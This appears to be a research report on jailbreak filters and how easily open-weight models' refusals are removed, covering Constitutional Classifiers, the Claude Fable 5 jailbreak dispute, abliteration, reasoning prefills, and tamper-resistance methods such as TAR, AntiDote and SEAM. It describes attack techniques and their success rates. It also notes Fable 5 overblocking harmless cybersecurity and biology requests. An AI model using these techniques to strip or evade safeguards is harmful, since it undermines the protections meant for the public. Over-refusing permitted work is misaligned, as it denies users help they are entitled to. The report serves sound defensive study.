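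- Training on known attacks. One defence had a reported success rate of 2%, which rose to 96%. Another, designed to stop jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases.
- Separate filters. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth.
- Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One had a failure rate of 76% against attackers who knew nothing of the check and 95% against those who knew how it worked.

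The second and third groups are the most worrying for a developer who relies on patches, because the patch cycle trains a filter on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise to new ones, and found that stacking several filters didn't solve the problem.

These experiments gave the attackers some advantages they might not have against a hosted model. The automated attack on the filters used each filter's confidence score to measure its progress, and a developer can keep that score private. The researchers also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and they did not try to measure how much computing power that would take. No one patched the filters or banned accounts during the attacks.

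The two studies suggest that a developer can block a known attack with little effort but shouldn't expect the resulting filter to stop a determined attacker. They don't establish how much work the next successful attack would take. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against less skilled attackers.

### How much work a filter can demand

Anthropic has tried to measure that work by paying people to attack its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on the great majority of forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that a novice would need detailed, reliable help with many separate steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one or two questions is much less dangerous.

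The method starts with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. A language model uses the list to produce training examples, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them. One classifier screens the user's request. Another checks the answer as the main model generates it and can stop it before it is finished. The method is well suited to patching because the developer can respond to a new threat by revising the list and generating new training examples.

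Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and the researchers estimate they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with about as much detail as the unprotected model.

One report appeared to succeed on all ten questions, but it depended on a software error. The system kept sending up to 128 more tokens (words or fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Fixing a jailbreak may therefore require changing the software around a classifier, in which case retraining the classifier would not help.

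The early version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical one. It refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power to run. Both increases are fairly modest, but it was the early version that withstood the 3,000 hours of human attacks.

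*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later testing found universal jailbreaks against a system of this kind. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless text. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. In response, the company redesigned the system in three stages and tested each version with eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a flaw as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

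| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk flaws found | Computing cost compared with the older system | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
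| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system is cheap because its first check uses calculations that the main model has already made. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it writes and turns the result into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. If the score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange too. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic. The system then calculates

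final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. The two make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either one alone.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Its lower cost is well established, but there is only weak evidence that it is harder to break than the previous version. The testers found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts, and at the previous version's flaw rate they would have found between one and two on average.

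Universal jailbreaks may exist even if nobody finds one in a competition. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the third system in the table, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. This fits what Nasr and colleagues found, since skilled people who keep trying can get through a filter that has stopped hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Even a successful jailbreak may not give an attacker the model's full abilities. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguised ways of asking Claude Opus 4 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science problems. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% with the disguises. The gap between the two attacks suggests, however, that attackers may find others that reduce the model's abilities less.

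### Fable 5 under government pressure

The release of Claude Fable 5 was a public test of the patch cycle. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the model on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

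The arrangement made the filters unusually important. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had described Fable as about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had considered too good at finding software flaws to release to the public. If someone broke the filters completely, any user could get abilities that Anthropic had meant for a few trusted organisations.

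The US government imposed its export controls three days after the launch. An administration official told Axios, in its *Scoop* (2026), that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official thought the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which could happen within weeks.

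Anthropic understood the report to concern Fable 5. This matters because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards to bypass, so a jailbreak of it would reveal less about how well Fable's filters worked. The company said the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws.

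Anthropic objected to this as a reason for withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases from leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process with clear technical grounds.

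Later evidence supports Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor, because weaker models could reproduce the findings. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. However, most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in returning the model to service.

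The official's case for delay is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how serious this particular jailbreak was. Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and extra weeks to repair important computer systems could be valuable whenever that happens. But the suspension also took the model away from people who might have used it to find and fix flaws.

The suspension stopped the jailbreak immediately, when the public version of Fable 5 had been available for only three days. If Anthropic had kept it running while developing the new classifier, the jailbreak might have worked for much longer. A developer that can't patch a serious jailbreak quickly can still shut the service down, but then every user loses access along with the attacker.

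The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies to the specific technique in the Amazon report and is little evidence of how well the classifier would work against modified versions. In tests by Peng and colleagues, one patch was about 16 times as effective at reducing familiar attacks as unseen variants. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while expert testers were still looking for one.

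The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting one. Under their proposal, urgency depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic plans to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the problem. It has also created a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and invited researchers to submit new ones.

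### The cost to harmless users

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 safer by blocking more requests that merely look suspicious. It calls these extra blocks a "safety margin". A jailbreak that slightly weakens a classifier's judgement may unlock only requests within this margin, which are probably harmless. Even before the new classifier added to the false alarms, Anthropic had made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

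At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had a much lower refusal rate of 0.05%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because that rate counts individual requests, and a session can contain many. The subject also affects how often safeguards are triggered, since few people need detailed help with chemical weapons, but programmers constantly look for flaws in their own software.

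The downside of blocking a request is less obvious when a weaker model answers it than when it is refused outright. After Fable 5 returned in July, some users thought Anthropic had made it less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), reports that an outside test found no change in the model itself. A classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

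The next version, released on 1 September, showed more clearly how much the safeguards might reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line tasks. paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack came from the weaker model that took over blocked requests. Passing requests to that model therefore limited what an attacker could gain but did not stop the attacks.

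A developer can reduce false alarms by improving its classifiers, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. The developer can also check who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next versions in November, said that Fable still had strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but that organisations doing legitimate work in those fields could apply for Mythos instead. This spares approved researchers many of the false alarms, but attackers might also gain access through the approval process.

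Work on safeguards can also delay new models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The company had been improving its filters and monitoring since June but still did not think they were ready for the next model.

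### An attacker who keeps coming back

A rough calculation helps explain what repeated patching can achieve against a persistent user who has no copy of the model. Suppose the attacker takes S days to find each jailbreak, which then works for L days before the developer blocks it. If the attacker starts looking for a new one only after losing the old one, the share of time with a working jailbreak is

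L / (S + L).

If an attacker needs 10 days to find each jailbreak and the developer needs 20 days to patch it, the attacker has access two-thirds of the time. If the developer patches within two days, this falls to one-sixth. If better filters also lengthen the attacker's search to 40 days, it drops below 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a developer benefits from both faster detection and stronger filters. The share reaches zero only if the developer blocks every jailbreak instantly or the attacker can never find another.

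Attackers can improve their odds by finding several jailbreaks and saving some for later, much as the BRICKSTORM intruders kept spare compromised devices. A patch for one type of attack may leave the others working. The developer's best response is to make searching for jailbreaks risky. Every failed attempt on a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, where monitoring may detect it and lead to a ban. A banned attacker needs a new account as well as a new jailbreak.

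This is a serious obstacle for someone who needs weeks of help from the model, and it may discourage attackers with limited time or skill. It offers less protection against someone who needs only a few answers, or a group that can pay people to keep searching. An attacker who can practise on a copy may also avoid much of the monitoring, because the failed attempts happen on a machine the developer can't see.

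## What happens to safety training once an attacker holds the weights?

An attacker who has a copy of the weights avoids most of the obstacles they would face with a hosted model. Safety training is the only safeguard stored in the copy, and the attacker can alter it. How well a copied model resists misuse therefore depends on how hard its refusals are to remove. In most published tests, removing them was cheap and left the model's abilities largely intact.

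### What a copy holder can do that a user cannot

When the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that the company had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the training remains.

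A copy holder can also keep trying for as long as they like. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the user's account banned with probability b. The chance of succeeding before being banned is

p / (p + b − pb).

If p is 1% and b is 4%, this is about 20%. Nobody can ban a copy holder, so b is zero and the formula gives 100%, which means that someone who keeps trying will eventually succeed. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and a banned user may open another account. But it shows how much of a hosted model's protection can come from watching for failed attempts, even when the model is no harder to jailbreak than the copy.

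A jailbreak also keeps working on the copy, because the holder can ignore later patches. But the most important difference is that the holder can change the weights. A jailbreak has to be included in each request or conversation, and it may work on some subjects but not others. Removing refusals changes the model once, and afterward it answers most plainly worded harmful requests from anyone.

An attacker who keeps a copy still has to pay for computers to run it. The technology blogger Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 is too big for a laptop and that its weights fill 141 files. Attackers can rent suitable machines, though, so the model's size limits who can run it privately but does not strengthen its refusals.

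### Why refusals come off easily

Safety training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that learned knowledge is hard to remove. An attacker who wants answers about chemistry therefore only has to undo the safety training, a later and much smaller change, rather than teach the model chemistry.

Two findings from 2024 help explain why that change is so easy to undo. The first concerns the long lists of numbers that a model calculates as it processes text. A "direction" is a pattern in which these numbers can rise and fall together. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found one direction in each that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones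 too. This is good evidence that the direction causes refusal and doesn't just accompany it.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer. A refusal usually follows an opening apology, but if the answer opens as though the model had agreed, the safety training has much less influence over the rest.

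In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) complicated the first finding. They found several independent directions that affect refusal, so suppressing one may leave some refusals in place. But an attacker only needs a change to the weights that stops most refusals, not the exact number of directions or a full account of how the model refuses.

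The second finding still seems to apply to at least one recent model, GLM-5.3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Vonk reports that when researchers at Anthropic supplied the start of that reasoning, as if the model had already decided to help, it went along with harmful tasks 92% of the time.

The Anthropic researchers also made a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) describes a sample of this version's reasoning about a user who wanted help to kill people. The model listed ethical reasons against helping, then tried to help anyway. This suggests that a model can still recognise a request as harmful after an attacker has removed its tendency to refuse, but it is a single example, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

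### The first price tags

Researchers showed that refusals were cheap to remove before they could explain why. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for a few dollars at most. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was a hosted model, and the researchers altered it through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so OpenAI could inspect the examples customers uploaded or delete an altered model. A developer can't step in this way once an attacker holds the weights. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) studied this case in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight, 70-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor for less than $200. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests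 fell to about 1%.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning could weaken refusals by accident. A company might train a model to answer questions about its products and unintentionally make it more willing to help with crimes. If the company then publishes the model or offers it as a service, an attacker can use the weakened model without altering it.

The main alternative to fine-tuning is abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress the patterns linked to refusal. It needs no further training, so it usually takes less computing power.

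### The safety gap

These early studies did not show how much harmful capability the refusals had been blocking. If a model has little information about biological weapons, removing its refusals gives an attacker little of value. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measures both a model's knowledge and how readily it answers, before and after its refusals are removed. The paper reports tests on Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

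To test knowledge, they used a published set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of the questions are harmless, but a model that does well on them is more likely to contain dangerous knowledge too. The researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that refusals wouldn't distort the score.

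For willingness, they wrote 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Another language model judged whether each response complied. The researchers then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is the difference in this figure between the altered model and the original.

The Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them raised compliance with the harmful questions from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. Because the altered models complied more often and the larger ones were more accurate, the gap between the altered and original models grew with size.

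For example, if removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama model, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. With their safeguards on, the two models would look almost equally safe, at 0.03 and 0.04.

The original models' scores stayed roughly constant with size because the larger models knew more but also refused more. A developer who tests only the finished product could therefore conclude that a bigger model is no more dangerous than a smaller one. That may be correct for a hosted model, but not for one that strangers can alter. The researchers found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

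The researchers acknowledge that the measure is crude. It assumes that a model that answers harmless questions correctly will be equally accurate on dangerous ones, which may overstate the danger. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so a small model's score includes some luck. Someone planning an attack also needs more than correct answers to short questions. But the basic result, that removal eliminated most of the refusals and left the knowledge in place, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

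### GLM-5.3, a current test

The Llama and Qwen models are old, and had little worth stealing compared with today's leading systems. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3, which is much more capable than either, and found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They tried three approaches, which Vonk describes separately, with 50 attempts for each variant in a simulated environment.

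| Approach | What the attacker needs | How often GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is taking part in a security exercise | Ordinary access as a user | 64% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reasoning | The weights, or a service that allows this | 92% |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% |

The altered model still refuses some harmful requests. Wright reports that the original refused about 90% of harmful requests on three public tests, while the altered version refused 3%, 2% and 12%. An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request or alter the model further.

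Abliteration took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time, which Vonk puts at roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The difference suggests that much of the 2,200 hours went to trial and error, which attackers can skip if somebody publishes a working method. Even $4,400 is less than 0.005% of $100 million, and leading models cost several times $100 million to develop.

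The attacker gets considerable capability for this money. In one test, the researchers asked models to build complete attacks on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release to the public, succeeded in 56. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.3 lower, putting it about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks overall, but agreed that it was the most capable open-weight model for such work.

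Fasano and colleagues add that these techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Only the first approach tests how strong the two companies' safety training is, because Anthropic's service doesn't let users supply the start of the model's reasoning and nobody outside the company has the weights to edit. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that Claude's refusals would last longer than GLM-5.3's if somebody stole a copy.

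Vonk points out that Anthropic also has a commercial reason to draw attention to the dangers of a cheap, open competitor. But outsiders had confirmed the main point before the report appeared. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. The problem is not limited to one model or one Chinese developer. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) describes removal experiments on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Z.ai's rival Moonshot.

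### What removal does to the rest of the model

Removing a model's refusals would be less worrying if it ruined the model. It might damage the model somewhat, since the same weights produce both the refusals and everything else. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) recommends testing an altered model's general knowledge, common sense and mathematics separately. Mathematics is especially sensitive because a small error in one step can make the final answer wrong.

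Some ways of removing safety training reduce the quality of a model's ordinary answers more than others. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* used a language model to rate the altered Llama models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically worsened the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops for larger models. Abliteration made almost no difference, but the researchers lacked the equipment to test it on the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

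A trivia question is also an easy test, while an attacker who wants help with a long project needs a model that can carry out many steps without going wrong. The evidence from GLM-5.3 is more relevant here because that model can do such work. Anthropic found no significant loss of ability after abliteration, and Vonk notes that the altered model did as well as the original on science questions.

Removal can still have side effects that tests of ability miss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and altered models from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family as they made economic bets. The altered models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. They also gave longer justifications and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Stated confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

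None of this reflected a real change in the models' betting skill, and the study found that the changes didn't come from a reduced ability to follow instructions. An attacker who relies on an altered model may therefore get worse judgement on some questions without noticing. That is a real drawback, but a small one for an attacker who would otherwise have a model that won't help at all.

### Why a better version doesn't solve the problem

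If a model's safety training turns out to be easy to remove, the developer could train the next version to refuse more firmly. This helps people who adopt the new version and don't modify it, but it doesn't change the old copies.

An attacker who stole the old weights from a hosted service can't get the new version without stealing it too. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the new version, so anyone can download it. The attacker can keep using the old version if the new one isn't much more capable, or otherwise download the new one and try to remove its refusals too.

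The developer of one recent form of abliteration says that the older form, which suppresses a single direction, increasingly fails on new models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested whether newer models are getting harder to strip of their safety training. He compared five pairs of older and newer models, including releases from Google, Alibaba and Mistral, by applying both forms of abliteration to each model and measuring how much refusal was left.

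With the older form, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than their predecessors. With the recent form, which uses optimisation to find the changes, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Some new models were considerably harder to strip of refusal, while at least one was much easier with the recent form. Young concluded that the outcome depended on the models, the method and the computing effort, and that knowing a model was newer was not enough to predict it.

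Even the improvements are less reliable than they look. Among the Gemma models, the increase with the older form came from one set of requests for malicious code, and it reversed on public test sets. Counting refusals by searching for typical phrases also gave results that differed from judging the answers by an average of 7 points per model, so a small difference between two versions may mean little.

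For a defender, the most effective attack matters more than the averages, because an attacker can try several methods on the same copy and keep whichever works best. A new model's safety training is harder to remove only if it resists every method, including those that people invent after the model's release.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own service on 14 August and says it held back the weights for another two weeks to finish safety testing and hardening. Anthropic later said that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards." Vonk thinks both accounts could be true, since whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks turned out to be removable. Ordinary safety training was not designed to withstand someone who can edit the weights, but researchers are working on safeguards meant to do so.

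### How little skill it now takes

In 2023, removing a model's refusals required someone who could fine-tune a language model and prepare suitable examples. Tools now automate much of this work. Mills (2026) reports in *Abliteration.ai Sells Permanent AI Safety Removal for $20 a Month* that in May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice used abliteration tools to remove refusals from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The modified models produced code for stealing credit card details and material on poisons.

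Many people don't need tools for removing safety training, because once somebody has altered a model and posted the result, everyone else can download it. Only one person has to do the work, so making removal a few times harder may hardly change how many people end up with an altered copy. Hardware still limits who can run the largest models.

Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, has removed that obstacle too by running altered open-weight models on its own servers and selling access to them. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company launched a version based on GLM-5.3 on 31 August. If Z.ai released the weights at the end of its two weeks, the launch came about three days later. Mills found that plans started at $20 a month.

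The company advertises the model for security testing and other work that mainstream models refuse. People with legitimate jobs do want this, and Wright mentions customers who complained that Claude Fable 5 blocked their harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. But the service also lets people with no technical knowledge use a powerful model with most of its refusals removed. Wright found no U.S. federal rule requiring developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

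Customers of such a service don't hold a copy of the model. Their requests go through Abliteration's computers, so the company could monitor the requests or close accounts. The company told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and Mills reports that it offers business customers audit logs and their own content rules. A careful attacker might therefore prefer a private copy. But Abliteration now decides what to block, and Z.ai cannot patch the model Abliteration sells.

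## Can safeguards be built to last inside a copy?

Developers who can't patch a copy have to build in protection before the weights leave their control, and that protection must survive anything a copy holder later does to the model. Researchers call this tamper resistance, and ordinary refusals have very little of it.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards last longer by removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model, training the model against simulated attacks, and keeping the knowledge out of the training data. A developer can also attack its own model before release to find out what attackers could turn it into.

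### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlike safety training, unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary texts, then trains the model to do badly on the forget set while performing as before on the retain set. One well-known method, RMU, pushes the model's internal calculations towards random noise when it processes text on the dangerous subject.

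Researchers usually check the result with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge closely related to dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model without that knowledge should get about 25% right by guessing.

Unlearning lowers a model's accuracy on this test, but retraining can restore most of what was lost. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the unlearning method RMU to Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.5 points. The researchers then fine-tuned the model in 26 ways, and its biosecurity accuracy rose to 64.9% on average.

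Attackers may need very little data to reverse unlearning. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent studies have done so by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

The speed of the recovery suggests that the safeguards never removed the knowledge. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reasoned that if a model has truly lost a subject, training it on unrelated material should not bring the subject back. They tested RepNoise, a safeguard meant to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the model largely recovered its ability to answer the harmful questions. They therefore advise caution about calling such methods "unlearning", since the information may still be in the model.

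Fine-tuning can also weaken a safeguard when the user means no harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text. The protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard without noticing.

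### Training against simulated attacks

If brief retraining undoes a safeguard, a developer can try simulating that retraining while training the model. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which starts from a model that has already been through unlearning or safety training. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. The developer then measures how well the safeguard held up in the copy and adjusts the original so that the next attack will do less damage. In the main experiments, the researchers repeated this cycle 750 times.

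The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

a × average of S(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ).

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and S measures how badly the safeguard has failed by then. The average covers several kinds of attack. R measures how much the model's ordinary abilities have declined, and a and b set the balance between the two goals. Without R, the developer could get a perfect score by filling the file with random numbers, which would prevent misuse but also make the model useless.

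The choice of S made a large difference. Earlier work had trained models to maximize the attacker's error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that with this training, the error rose sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. They got better results by training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word.

They then tested TAR with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the WMDP questions. The middle column gives the results for whichever of four other methods best resisted the attacks.

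| Subject | No safeguard | Best other method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

These were by far the best results reported until then, although the loss of general knowledge was large. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked on the protected model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning still worked fairly well against the knowledge safeguard.

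The main result did not hold up in outside testing. Qi and colleagues took the published TAR model for biosecurity and repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. The best rerun of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the unprotected model's. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine, but an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result.

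The researchers also found that some attacks had probably failed because TAR made the first few steps of retraining so unstable that they damaged the model. When the researchers adjusted an attack to avoid this instability, it reliably recovered most of the forbidden knowledge. Training on the retain set, which should contain none of that knowledge, also restored most of it.

Even before any retraining, the first published version of the model could answer more biosecurity questions correctly than its score suggested. Its accuracy was near 25% in the standard test format but above 45% when the researchers used the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

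Of the 28 attacks in the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same data with different settings. Averages obscured some of the weakness, because a good average over such similar attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard can withstand the best one.

### AntiDote and SEAM

TAR also takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to simulate an attack repeatedly. In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal replaced the simulated retraining with a second neural network, which uses the main model's internal activity to generate a small set of weight changes intended to make the model favour harmful answers. Training alternates between making these changes more damaging and teaching the main model to give safe answers despite them. The main model trains on ordinary tasks separately, with the harmful changes removed, so that learning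 to resist attacks interferes less with its other abilities.

Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters. Across 52 attacks, including jailbreaks and changes to the weights, it was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier methods. Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 0.5%. If the results hold up, AntiDote avoids most of the loss in general ability that TAR caused for ordinary users. But TAR's results also looked strong until other researchers tried to break it, and AntiDote's attacking network produces only one type of change to the weights, while a real attacker can make others.

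SEAM is instead designed to make harmful retraining backfire. Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's error on the training examples. SEAM trains the model so that the direction that improves it at harmful tasks is as close as possible to the opposite of the direction that improves it at harmless ones. An attacker who trains the model to be more harmful should then also make it worse at everything else, leaving it of little use.

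An attacker who doesn't retrain the model never sets off this trap. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested SEAM and TAR against two attacks that need no retraining: abliteration and supplying the start of the model's answer. Across several small models and three sets of harmful requests, attack success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

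SEAM did particularly badly. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, abliteration succeeded against it in 73% to 96% of cases, depending on the set of requests, nearly as often as against the same model without SEAM. TAR did better, with abliteration succeeding 26% of the time on the set where it succeeded 73% of the time against SEAM. Supplying the start of the answer did little by itself on the 8-billion-parameter models.

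Kuo and colleagues gave the attacker up to 96 variants of abliteration for this model and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. This overstates how many requests a single altered copy would answer. But the ten variants they chose in advance as most promising achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average, so an attacker wouldn't need a long search.

The study tested how well refusals last, whereas TAR's strongest results were for unlearning, so it doesn't measure how much forbidden biology someone could recover from the main TAR model. It does show that both defences rest on the mistaken assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. Most models already contain a great deal of knowledge, and the attacker only has to stop them from refusing.

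Kuo and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding abliteration to the attacks a model is trained to resist. This lowered the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%, a modest improvement that helps only models not yet released.

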